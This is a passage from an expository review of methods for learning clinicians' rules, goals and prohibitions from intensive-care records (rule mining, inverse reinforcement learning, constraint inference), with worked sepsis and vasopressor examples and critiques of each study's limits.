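The product is large when the rate is high at the times C happened, and the exponential is small when the rate is high at other times. A rule that often matches without C following therefore gets a low weight.

There are too many possible rules to try them all. Yang and colleagues start with no rules, use a neural network to search for the one that would most improve the fit, add it, recompute all the weights, and repeat until no new rule improves the fit. In simulated data with known rules, this method recovered almost all of the rules, but the researchers had supplied two of the events in advance.

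Many clinical rules have at least two conditions, and a different method did much worse on simulated rules with several parts. In *Learning Temporal Rules from Noisy Time-Series Data*, Samel, Zhao and colleagues (2022) mixed rules containing one time relation, such as "A before B," with rules containing two. The program's ten best guesses included the correct rule 80% of the time for rules with one relation and 9% of the time for rules with two.

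### How doctors judged the rules

Both groups also applied their methods to 2,023 patients with sepsis in MIMIC and asked doctors to review the results. Both chose urine output, which falls when the circulation fails, as the event to explain. The rules therefore predict a patient's condition, not a clinician's decisions.

Doctors judged three of Samel and colleagues' top 50 rules for normal urine output to be relevant. A simpler version of the method, which counted how often relations and outcomes occurred together, produced no relevant rules in its top 50 because common relations filled the list. One of the three relevant rules links normal urine output to drinking water after a high oxygen reading and after a high carbon dioxide reading. Patients who can drink are probably recovering already, so an agent should not treat this rule as advice to give water. Samel and colleagues likewise describe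 their rules as "observed facts," not treatment rules, and none of the rules contains a drug.

Yang and colleagues list 18 rules, nine of which include drugs or fluids. Doctors accepted some of the program's rules unchanged and corrected others that did not entirely fit the biology of sepsis. The corrected set matched the records better than the original, which suggests that the program's search had missed some good rules.

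A rule can make medical sense but explain almost nothing in the records. One of the 18 rules links low blood pressure, high blood urea and acidic blood to low urine output, which is plausible in a patient whose kidneys are failing. Its weight is 0.0015, so a match raises the rate by about 0.15%. The doctors' approval shows that the rule agrees with what they already knew, but not that it matters much in these records.

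The timing in the rules is also less informative than it looks. The method was designed to learn the order of events, but 15 of the 18 rules contain only "equal" relations, which link events that occur at the same time. One, for example, combines low sodium, low chloride and high creatinine. Laboratories often measure all three in one blood sample, so the shared time may reflect when the blood was drawn rather than the course of the disease.

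The rules that include drugs would be the riskiest for an agent to misread. In one rule, low urine output together with intravenous fluid and dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, leads to normal urine output. Its weight of 0.45 means that a match multiplies the rate of recovery by about 1.6. Some of those patients might have recovered without dobutamine, and the weight does not show whether the drug helped, so an agent could be wrong to read the rule as a treatment recommendation.

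Yang and colleagues reduced each measurement to low, normal or high, which would put a lactate of 2.5 and one of 5 in the same category. Cao and colleagues later added the numerical values to the model. *Logic-Logit* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2026) models choices directly and allows for several types of decision-maker, each with its own if-then rules. That might suit a treatment such as methylene blue, where a single average rule would describe neither the sepsis panelists who avoid it nor the few who use it regularly.

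### What a frequency can settle

Suppose a hospital's timestamps are reliable, and its nurses lower the norepinephrine dose in 30% of the hours that follow a lactate of 5 or more, compared with 15% of all hours on the drug. The lift, or ratio of these two rates, is 2. This is good evidence that dose cuts are more common after a high lactate in this hospital, and it would help a program predict the next order or flag an unusual one.

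The lift would be the same whether the pattern came from a habit, an objective, a prohibition or unrecorded decisions to withdraw treatment. A higher lift would not mean the practice was safer. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not ensure that common behavior reflects good decisions.

Order frequencies are therefore better suited to suggesting options than to restricting them. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* (2022) used past orders to suggest tests for children to have before seeing a hormone specialist. Most of the specialists surveyed found the suggestions appropriate for three common reasons for referral, but the researchers still judged the program too inaccurate to place orders by itself. A referring doctor can ignore an unnecessary test on a list, but if an agent withheld norepinephrine because of similar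 counts, the patient could die before anyone questioned the decision.

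## Inferring what clinicians are trying to achieve

Order counts show what clinicians do but not what they are trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to infer their goals from their recorded decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a researcher chooses a reward, such as +1 for survival, and a program searches for the policy that maximizes it. In IRL, the program searches for a reward that would make the recorded decisions good choices.

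An agent that knows clinicians' goals can apply them to a patient unlike any in the records, where it has no comparable treatment to copy. For example, if clinicians want adequate blood pressure at the lowest workable vasopressor dose, the agent can weigh those two aims for the new patient. Clinicians don't always list all their goals when asked. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives the example of an intensivist who says that vasopressors are for raising blood pressure but doesn't mention also trying to keep the dose low.

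### From choices to a reward

Much of this work uses maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008). A driver trades off time, distance and awkward turns, but the GPS data show only the route. Similarly, a patient's record shows only a trajectory, τ, the sequence of states and actions during a stay.

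The researcher first chooses features to count in each trajectory, such as hours of low blood pressure. Each feature f gets a weight θ, and the total reward is

R(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + …

The model then assumes that

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Clinicians in this model usually choose well but sometimes don't. When the effect of a treatment is uncertain, as it is in a hospital, the formula also includes the chance of each change in the patient's condition.

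Suppose, for simplicity, that a patient in septic shock can follow only two courses.

| | Course A: the clinician raises the dose early | Course B: the clinician keeps the dose low |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with mean arterial pressure below 65 | 2 | 6 |
| Hours on high-dose norepinephrine | 6 | 1 |

The program starts with a guess, say −0.5 for each hour of low pressure and −0.2 for each hour on a high dose. Course A then has a reward of −2.2 and course B has −3.2, so the model gives A a probability of 73% and B 27%. But suppose that clinicians in the records chose A for 90% of patients. The program corrects each weight according to the rule

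change in θ ∝ observed average of f − expected average of f.

In the records, patients averaged 2.4 hours of low pressure and 5.5 hours on a high dose. Under the model's current guess at the penalties, they would average 3.1 and 4.7 hours. Clinicians accepted less low pressure and more high-dose time than that, so the program raises the penalty for low pressure and lowers the penalty for high doses. It repeats this until the expected averages match the observed ones.

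### Many rewards fit the same choices

The program can match these records exactly, but the answer isn't unique. To make A nine times as likely as B, the reward for A only has to exceed the reward for B by ln 9, or about 2.2. All of these weights do that:

| Weight per hour of low pressure | Weight per hour on a high dose | What clinicians appear to want |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | 0 | To avoid low pressure, whatever the dose |
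| −1.05 | −0.40 | To avoid both low pressure and high doses |
| 0 | +0.44 | To give high doses for their own sake |

Records from more varied patients would rule out some of these. For example, if clinicians stopped the drug as soon as a patient's pressure recovered, the third row would fit the records badly.

Other ambiguities remain no matter how many patients there are. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that adding 1 to every reward leaves the decisions unchanged, at least if treatment doesn't alter the number of time steps. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes all treatments equally good, so any behavior is optimal. The maximum-entropy formula does rule out a constant reward here, because with that reward the formula would predict A and B equally often.

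A less obvious ambiguity affects how people read a learned reward. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe an earlier result that any reward R has the same best policy as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Suppose R counts only survival, and Φ is the lactate level with a minus sign. With γ close to 1, the added term is roughly the fall in lactate during each step. Over a whole stay, the additions cancel except at the two ends. If Φ has a fixed value once the stay is over, the only part left is the lactate on arrival, which no treatment can change.

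A reward that adds points whenever lactate falls can therefore lead to the same decisions as one with no lactate term. This is harmless if the agent uses the whole reward, but it makes it misleading to present the lactate term on its own as an unwritten rule that clinicians treat to lower lactate. A reward also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any penalty, so inferring strict prohibitions requires a different method.

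### Early uses in intensive care

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied IRL to weaning patients off ventilators and to sedation. They wanted to recover the rewards that clinicians "have in mind" and treated the recorded trajectories as presumably optimal.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez studied hypotension, or low blood pressure, in 16,502 patients from MIMIC. They trained a program to tell clinicians' decisions from a learned policy's decisions, and adjusted the reward until the two were hard to tell apart. To let doctors check the reward, they limited it to five measurements, each split into low, medium and high. This gave 243 combinations, of which about 73 had a meaningful reward.

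The policy based on this readable reward chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, and it matched the clinicians' choice 64% of the time. A policy based on an unrestricted reward matched it 71% of the time, and a program that simply imitated clinicians matched it 74% of the time. The mismatches were mostly at high doses, where safety rules probably matter most.

The reward penalized low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate. An intensivist who reviewed it agreed with these extremes, but thought the model's cutoff for low blood pressure, about 47 mmHg, was too low. He suggested that clinicians might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. If so, 47 is a level to avoid, and an agent that started treatment only at that point would be too late. He was less convinced by the middle of the scale, where the model sometimes gave more weight to creatinine, a measure of kidney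 function, than to blood pressure. The order of these middle rewards also changed between training runs, while the extremes stayed much the same.

### Two explanations for inconsistent decisions

Clinicians often give different treatments to patients whose records look the same. Maximum-entropy IRL models these differences as random noise, but they may have a cause. Bovenzi and colleagues assume that some clinicians made mistakes. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the clinicians were right and knew something the record omits.

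Take a patient with a lactate of 5 whose clinician lowers the norepinephrine when most others would raise it.

| | Bovenzi and colleagues | Benac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The clinician probably erred | The clinician knew something that isn't in the record |
| What the program does | Removes the stay if it departs far enough from the consensus | Adds a hidden factor for this patient |
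| Main danger | Discarding good decisions that are unusual | Excusing real mistakes |

### Removing the decisions that look wrong

Bovenzi and colleagues studied the MIMIC sepsis patients described earlier and 4,488 patients with hypotension. They fitted a maximum-entropy reward to all the trajectories in each group and used it to find the best action in every state. They then scored each trajectory by how far its decisions fell short:

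C = exp(average of [r_selected − r_best]),

where r_selected is the expected reward of the clinician's action and r_best is that of the best action. If a patient's three decisions fall short by 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the average shortfall is 0.2 and C is e^−0.2, or 0.82. A perfect trajectory scores 1. In their main analysis, they removed the worst-scoring half of the trajectories and fitted a new reward to the rest.

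For hypotension, the new reward penalized severe illness more strongly. In the 25 patient groups with the lowest rewards, average lactate rose from 4.5 to 5.3 mmol/L after pruning, and the average level of a liver enzyme that signals injury doubled. The groups with the highest rewards barely changed. Removing half of the trajectories at random did not produce this trend, so the scoring identified a distinct set of patients.

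The sepsis results are harder to interpret. The changes in reward were spread more evenly across states, and rewards varied a lot between the two rounds of fitting. Bovenzi and colleagues say that pruning moved the best-rated groups closer to clinical norms, and average heart rate did fall from 91 to 86. But the patients in those groups were all breathing 100% oxygen after pruning, compared with an average of 97% before. Room air is 21% oxygen, and clinicians don't aim to keep patients on pure oxygen. The reward probably reflects which patients had this measurement, or how the researchers filled in missing values.

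There is only weak evidence that the removed decisions were mistakes. Trajectory removal had no detectable relationship with in-hospital death for either condition (p = 0.29 and 0.51). Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is a crude measure and that recovery of vital signs or length of stay might be more informative. They also found that Black patients with hypotension received care further from the consensus than White patients did, which raises the separate problem of unequal care.

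The method is also circular. The first reward is based on all the clinicians' decisions, so it mostly reflects the majority, and the program then uses it to decide which clinicians to ignore. The remaining decisions will agree more closely even if the majority was wrong. Suppose 70% of clinicians avoid a drug that helps a certain kind of patient. The first reward mostly reflects their decisions, so the program gives the other 30% low scores, and the second reward makes the drug look even worse.

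Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first model could lead them to remove useful data. They suggest starting the fit from several random points, or removing fewer trajectories over more rounds. Both changes would make the result more stable, but the majority pattern would still determine which trajectories are removed.

Scoring whole stays can also rate one serious error as better than many trivial ones. If one decision in a stay of 18 has a shortfall of 1 and the rest have none, the average shortfall is 0.06. A stay with a trivial shortfall of 0.1 at every step scores worse. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that rank whole trajectories, because most decisions come at stable moments when any reasonable treatment would do, and only a few are critical. Its method spreads a trajectory's rank unevenly over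 the individual decisions to give the critical ones more weight.

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) judges decisions by clinical criteria set in advance rather than by consensus. It flags individual decisions that were followed by immediate harm when a better option was evident. The method uses the flagged and remaining decisions to train good, mixed and poor policies, then learns a reward that ranks them in that order. On 19,711 sepsis trajectories, estimated mortality under the resulting policy was 19.6% lower than under the best alternative method. That estimate comes from stored records, and a patient who got worse after a decision might have done so anyway. The criteria also have to come from existing medical knowledge, so they help least where a rule is unwritten.

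*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) disputes the premise that departing from a learned policy is evidence of error. It proposes that programs treat clinicians as teachers and learn from the cases where they override an AI recommendation. An override at least shows that the clinician saw the recommendation and rejected it, which an ordinary treatment record does not show.

### Looking for the smallest missing fact

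Benac and colleagues illustrate the opposite assumption with a simple case. Treatment A works best for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and every doctor chooses correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure.

A standard IRL program treats the patients as identical, with 25% given A and 75% given B. Under the exponential model, B must be three times as likely as A, so its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A and counts a quarter of the decisions as poor. An agent with this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients with low blood pressure who need A.

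Benac and colleagues instead give each patient n a set of hidden adjustments, zₙ, to the shared reward. They look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the recorded decisions look close to optimal:

minimize Σ‖zₙ‖, subject to (mismatch between recorded and optimal actions) ≤ ζ,

where ‖zₙ‖ is the size of the adjustments for patient n and ζ is the mismatch the researcher will tolerate.

If the program must give every recorded decision in the example a probability of 95%, the recorded treatment needs a reward advantage of ln 19, or 2.9. For a patient who got A, the program must cancel B's advantage of 1.1 and add 2.9 for A, an adjustment of 4.0. For a patient who got B, it only has to raise B's advantage from 1.1 to 2.9, an adjustment of 1.8. The average adjustment is about 2.4. If the dataset included blood pressure, the shared reward could favor A when pressure is low and B when it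 is high, and the adjustments could shrink to zero. Their size is therefore a rough measure of how much relevant information is missing, but it doesn't show what that information is.

The program first fits a shared reward to the recorded data as closely as it can. It then freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, so they account only for what the shared reward doesn't explain.

Benac and colleagues first tested this on navigation tasks in which they knew what was hidden. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined the route, 1.1 when one fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts controlled the two turns. The measure rose with the number of hidden facts, not the number of decisions they affected.

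They then used a simulator of brain tumor treatment, with a monthly decision about chemotherapy for up to 30 months, and hid different parts of the patient's state. They also used 1,684 intensive care stays with hypotension from MIMIC. Each hour, clinicians gave a vasopressor, a dose of fluid, both or neither.

| Setting | What the program could see | Decisions matched by standard IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
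|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor simulator | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumor simulator | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumor simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

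In the simulator, the adjustments grew as Benac and colleagues hid more information. In the intensive care data, adding weak predictors made almost no difference, while adding all the measurements cut the adjustment by more than half. This is good evidence that the size of the adjustment depends on how useful the information is, and not just on the number of variables.

Some of the rise from 63% to 89% would appear even if the clinicians had been choosing at random, because the program fits each patient's adjustments to the same decisions that it then tries to match. It has 120 adjustable numbers per stay, while the average stay has only about 60 decisions. A penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero, but Benac and colleagues acknowledge that, with no limit on size, the adjustments could encode every action.

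The remaining adjustment of 5.63 shows how much information would have to be missing from the MIMIC records if the clinicians were nearly always right. It doesn't prove that the records lack important facts, because if two doctors treated identical patients differently out of habit, the program would count their disagreement as missing information about the patients.

### Why the records cannot settle it

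In the blood-pressure example, both explanations predict that 25% of patients will get A, so they fit the records equally well, no matter how many records there are.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behavior:

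p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. Applied to clinicians who lower norepinephrine as lactate rises, three of the possible accounts are:

- They want nothing in particular and lower the dose whatever the reward, which amounts to a habit.
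- They want exactly what they do, and do it perfectly.
- They want the opposite, and get it wrong every time.

The third account is absurd, but it is consistent with the records. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that measure, the three accounts above are about as simple as any explanation can be, while a realistic account of a person with sensible goals and particular weaknesses is more complex. More data of the same kind can't solve the problem, because their argument assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly.

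IRL therefore needs assumptions from outside the data, such as that clinicians usually try to help their patients. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) argues that researchers needn't go as far as assuming that clinicians make perfect decisions. They can fix some parts of the model, such as the goal, and use the data to estimate others, such as how biased a clinician's beliefs about the patient are. This is more realistic, but researchers still have to choose which parts to fix.

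In intensive care, missing information is often a more plausible first explanation than clinician error. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes it as a core problem that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record captures incompletely. Clinicians also make mistakes, so a decision that Bovenzi and colleagues' program flags is best treated as a case for review.

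New evidence can distinguish between these explanations. In the example, a researcher could find the missing blood pressures for a few dozen patients and check whether those who got A had low readings. Comparing doctors would also help. If every doctor gave A to about a quarter of their patients, differences between patients would be a likely cause. If a quarter of the doctors always gave A, habit would be more likely, unless those doctors also saw different kinds of patients.

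### Learning goals from discharge summaries

Clinical notes are another source of evidence because they contain clinicians' own judgments. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used discharge summaries to learn a reward without assuming that the recorded treatment was optimal. They had a language model rate the summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC on a scale of 1 to 5. A 1 meant a sudden death that might have been avoidable, a 2 a prolonged or inevitable death, a 3 survival with severe lasting problems, and a 5 a good recovery.

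They then paired stays with different ratings and trained a reward to predict which had gone better:

P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)].

R is the sum of the rewards at each step, so the program has to work out which states and doses tend to occur in the better stays. The formula has the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL, but it compares how two patients' stays went instead of comparing clinicians' choices with the alternatives they had.

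The language model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues weighted each pair of summaries by the product of their ratings. Finally, they used the reward to train a treatment policy by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records without trying treatments on patients.

Three clinicians also rated 150 of the summaries. The model's agreement with them was 0.910 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, nearly the same as their agreement with one another, 0.917. Agreement was lower on how informative a summary was for sepsis treatment, at 0.661 between the model and the clinicians and 0.684 among the clinicians.

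To evaluate the policy, Tan and colleagues measured how far its recommended doses were from the doses each patient received. They compared it with policies trained on other rewards, including one based only on survival. After adjustment for age and initial severity, a distance one standard deviation larger went with:

| Outcome | Policy learned from notes | Policy based on survival only |
|---|---|---|
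| Days alive without organ support in the first week | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer |
| Time until shock resolved | 7.8 hours longer | 5.1 hours longer |
| Log-odds of death in the hospital | 0.48 higher | 0.50 higher |

Patients whose care was closer to the notes-based policy recovered faster, and closeness to this policy was linked to survival about as strongly as closeness to the survival-based policy. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the advantage in days without organ support was smaller. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the ratings between patients before training, the learned reward had almost no relationship with any outcome.

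Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, and they may not mean that the policy would help. Clinicians give more drugs to patients who are getting worse. A policy that recommends moderate doses will therefore differ most from actual care in the patients who deteriorate, even if following it would have made no difference to them. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start doesn't remove this effect.

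Some of the outcomes also overlap with the ratings. The rating scale separates patients who died from those who survived, and the summaries include where the patient went after discharge. Tan and colleagues tested the reward against death and discharge destination, so a strong correlation with those outcomes is partly due to this overlap. The results for time in shock are more informative, because the rating doesn't depend on it so directly.

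A larger concern is that the program may learn how doctors write. Doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the stay ended, so they may describe the same early decision as prompt treatment if the patient lived and as a failed attempt if the patient died. The model agreed closely with the three clinicians, but they were all reading the same text, so the agreement shows that the model interprets summaries much as doctors do, not that the summaries describe the care accurately.

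How clearly doctors write also affects how much their patients' care influences what the program learns. If two summaries are each rated 0.9 for informativeness, their pair gets a weight of 0.81, before any adjustment for the difference in outcome. Two patients with the same treatment but vaguer summaries, each rated 0.5, get a weight of 0.25. The pair whose doctors wrote more clearly about shock therefore counts about three times as much. Tan and colleagues also had to exclude stays without a suitable summary, and they list documentation bias and selection of well-documented patients among their limitations.

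The method discards much of the useful information in notes. In the running example, a summary might record that the family had chosen comfort care, so the team reduced the norepinephrine while the lactate was rising. That sentence would show that the pattern was not a rule about lactate. But the language model turns the summary into one rating for the stay, which would be low, and the learned reward could then treat lowering the dose as a cause of bad outcomes. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work use notes written during the stay. A note from the evening when the dose was lowered would be more likely to include the reason.

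## Inferring what clinicians avoid

A clinician who never gives a high dose may be weighing its risks against its benefits, or may treat it as off limits. The records look the same until circumstances change. Suppose a high vasopressor dose is worth 10 points to a patient and a moderate dose 9, but clinicians always choose the moderate one. A 1.5-point penalty that lowers the high dose's value to 8.5 would explain this, and so would a prohibition. For a sicker patient, the moderate dose might be worth only 8, while the high dose is still worth 10 before any penalty. An agent that had learned the penalty would then give the high dose, but one that had learned the prohibition would not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic, with routes instead of doses, to show that penalties and constraints lead to different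 behavior in new settings.

Constraint inference is a family of methods for finding prohibitions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning produces penalties. The researcher usually supplies the reward, and the program searches for states or actions that the experts seem to treat as forbidden.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

Much of this work builds on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the maximum-entropy model, in which trajectories with higher rewards are more likely, and add a set of constraints, C:

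P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if the trajectory τ breaks no constraint, and 0 if it does.

Z(C) is the same sum as in inverse reinforcement learning, but only over permitted trajectories. The reward and the recorded trajectories are fixed, so the program can change only Z(C). Each prohibition removes some trajectories from the sum, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The best prohibition removes many trajectories that are likely under the model but never appear in the records.

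The program first calculates how often people would do each thing if nothing were forbidden. Of the things that never appear in the records, it then forbids the one with the highest expected frequency, recalculates, and repeats. It stops when another prohibition would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behavior, because without a limit like this, the best fit would always come from forbidding everything that nobody did.

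Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 recorded routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move led away from the goal and would have been rare even if allowed. They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

### Twenty decisions without a high dose

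Suppose a program has records of 20 decisions about norepinephrine. The options were a low, medium or high dose, the researcher has given all three the same reward, and no clinician chose the high one. With no constraints, each dose has a probability of 1/3, so the probability of the recorded decisions is (1/3)²⁰. If the program forbids the high dose, the other two each have a probability of 1/2, and the records have a probability of (1/2)²⁰. The prohibition makes the records more likely by a factor of

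(1/2)²⁰ / (1/3)²⁰ = (3/2)²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

The factor is the same whether the high dose was dangerous, the pharmacy had run out of the drug in the strength needed for that dose, or none of the 20 patients needed that much. With 200 decisions, the factor would be more than 10³⁵, but the program still couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

This follows from Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint, which covers anything "infeasible or prohibited." In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Someone predicting the car's movements can treat the two alike, but a hospital agent has to distinguish between them, because a treatment avoided during a drug shortage can be used again when the shortage ends, while one avoided because it endangers patients usually remains dangerous.

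The result also depends heavily on the assumed reward. If the high dose is worth 2 points less than the others, because most patients do well without it, clinicians would choose it only about 6% of the time under the model. Twenty decisions could then easily include no high dose even if it were allowed, and the records are only about 3.7 times as likely if the dose is forbidden as if it is allowed. Most of the apparent evidence that the dose was forbidden therefore comes from the researcher's assumption about how useful it would have been.

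But if even one of the 20 patients did get the high dose, the records would be impossible under the prohibition, so the program must reject the rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Hospital records contain emergencies and typing errors, so this version of the method would miss many real rules that clinicians occasionally break.

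### From a list of prohibitions to a neural network

Checking every state and action separately is impractical when dozens of continuous measurements describe each patient. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network that rates each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed).

They illustrate it with two bridges. The lower one is the shorter route, but a lion is sitting on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so a program trained there to reach the goal quickly takes the lower bridge. The method compares the two routes and reduces the rating of the lower bridge, which only the program used. It then retrains the program under the new ratings and repeats the comparison. An added penalty pushes the network toward explaining the expert's behavior with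 as few prohibitions as possible.

The program has to test its own behavior in each round, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable with patients. A hospital version therefore needs another source of examples of forbidden behavior.

### The Constraint Transformer, step by step

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, generated those examples with a model. They were responding to a problem with an earlier learning program. On MIMIC sepsis records, it recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.44% of cases, compared with 2.27% for physicians. It also recommended dose changes of more than 0.75 between consecutive four-hour windows in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for physicians.

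Their method, the Constraint Transformer, has four steps:

1. A generative model learns from the records to predict the next dose, the patient's next state and the next reward. One of its inputs is the total reward still to come, so researchers can request a stay that turns out well.
2. The researchers give this model the starting condition of real patients and request a very high reward. It generates stays of ten windows, or 40 hours, which they label "violating."
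3. A second network learns a cost that is high for the violating stays and low for the real ones.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

The second network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to some earlier entries in the stay than to others. The cost of a stay is

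C(τ) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …,

where cₜ is the cost at step t, given everything up to that point, and wₜ is the weight that attention assigns to that step. In principle, a dose of 0.40 could therefore cost little for a patient who has been on 0.35 for hours and a lot for one who was on 0.05 in the previous window.

The method's weak point is that it labels treatments "violating" based on the requested reward, without evidence of harm. The reward in this study increases mainly when a patient's organ function improves, so requesting a very high reward means requesting an unusually good recovery. The method assumes that clinicians would already be using a treatment generated for such a request if it were permissible. Fang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation because clinicians may not be making the best possible decisions. If clinicians underuse an effective treatment, the network could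 learn to treat it as forbidden.

The network could also learn to recognize flaws in the generated data, such as impossible values, which make generated stays easy to tell from real ones but have nothing to do with safety. Generated values for most variables fell within their legal range more than 99% of the time, but those for sex and readmission did so only 60% to 70% of the time.

### Did it find the clinicians' limit?

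The learned cost rises as lactate increases, as organ failure worsens, and as blood pressure moves outside the normal range. Patients with higher costs also died more often. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions, but a measure of how ill the patients were would produce the same pattern. A patient with a lactate of 5 mmol/L may have a high cost whatever dose the clinician chooses.

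To test the policies, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died. They ranked the patients by how close the policy's recommended doses were to the doses they had received, and calculated the percentage of survivors in the closer half. A random ranking would give 50% on average. They tested four algorithms this way, running each one with no cost, with a cost written by hand, with a cost written by the language model GPT-4, and with the inferred cost.

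| Algorithm | No cost | Hand-written cost | Language model's cost | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 56.2% |
| COptiDICE | 51.3% | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| BCQ-Lag | 49.4% | 53.7% | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| CDT | 58.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |

The inferred cost gave the best results with three of the four algorithms. With CDT, the best of them, it added only 1.1 points, which is less than the reported variation between training runs. The gain with VOCE is more convincing. With BCQ-Lag, the language model's cost, which is only a short list of limits on fluid, vasopressor dose and sudden dose increases, scored more than three points higher than the inferred cost.

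The score is also a poor guide to safety. The hand-written cost function penalized vasopressor doses above 1.0, but the CDT policy trained with it never recommended more than 0.0011, which is practically no drug. Fang and colleagues call this insufficient for treatment. The policy still scored 57.8%, probably because patients who needed little vasopressor were more likely to survive.

With the inferred cost, the highest dose that CDT recommended was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that Fang and colleagues give as typical. They nevertheless describe this maximum as more appropriate and not overly conservative. Physicians exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, so they clearly had no general limit at 0.11, and the policy is much stricter than the clinicians whose limit it was supposed to recover.

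The excess caution may come from the last step of the method rather than from the inferred cost. The hand-written cost had a known limit of 1.0, yet the same algorithm produced a policy whose maximum dose was about 900 times lower. The doses a constrained policy recommends are therefore unreliable evidence of the limit in its cost. To find the inferred limit, a researcher would need to hold a patient's history fixed, vary only the dose and see where the cost rises.

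The patient in the running example has a mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg, which is below target. If that patient were already on a dose of 0.30, an agent that enforced a maximum of 0.11 would cut the dose by almost two-thirds.

Estimates of how the policy would perform also disagree. It had the best value of the ten policies compared under importance sampling, which reweights old records to resemble a new policy, but the worst (−3.08) under the doubly robust method, which adds a model of outcomes. A policy of giving no drugs scored −1.55, and random treatment scored −0.35.

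The policy's reported error of 1.13 is hard to reconcile with its low doses. Giving no vasopressor to anyone had a typical error of 0.32 relative to physicians' doses, so a policy whose doses are all between 0 and 0.11 could have an error of at most 0.43. The two analyses may have used different scales or different versions of the policy. The study shows that an inferred cost can stop a program from recommending extreme doses, but there is little evidence that it recovered a rule clinicians follow.

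### Limits written by hand

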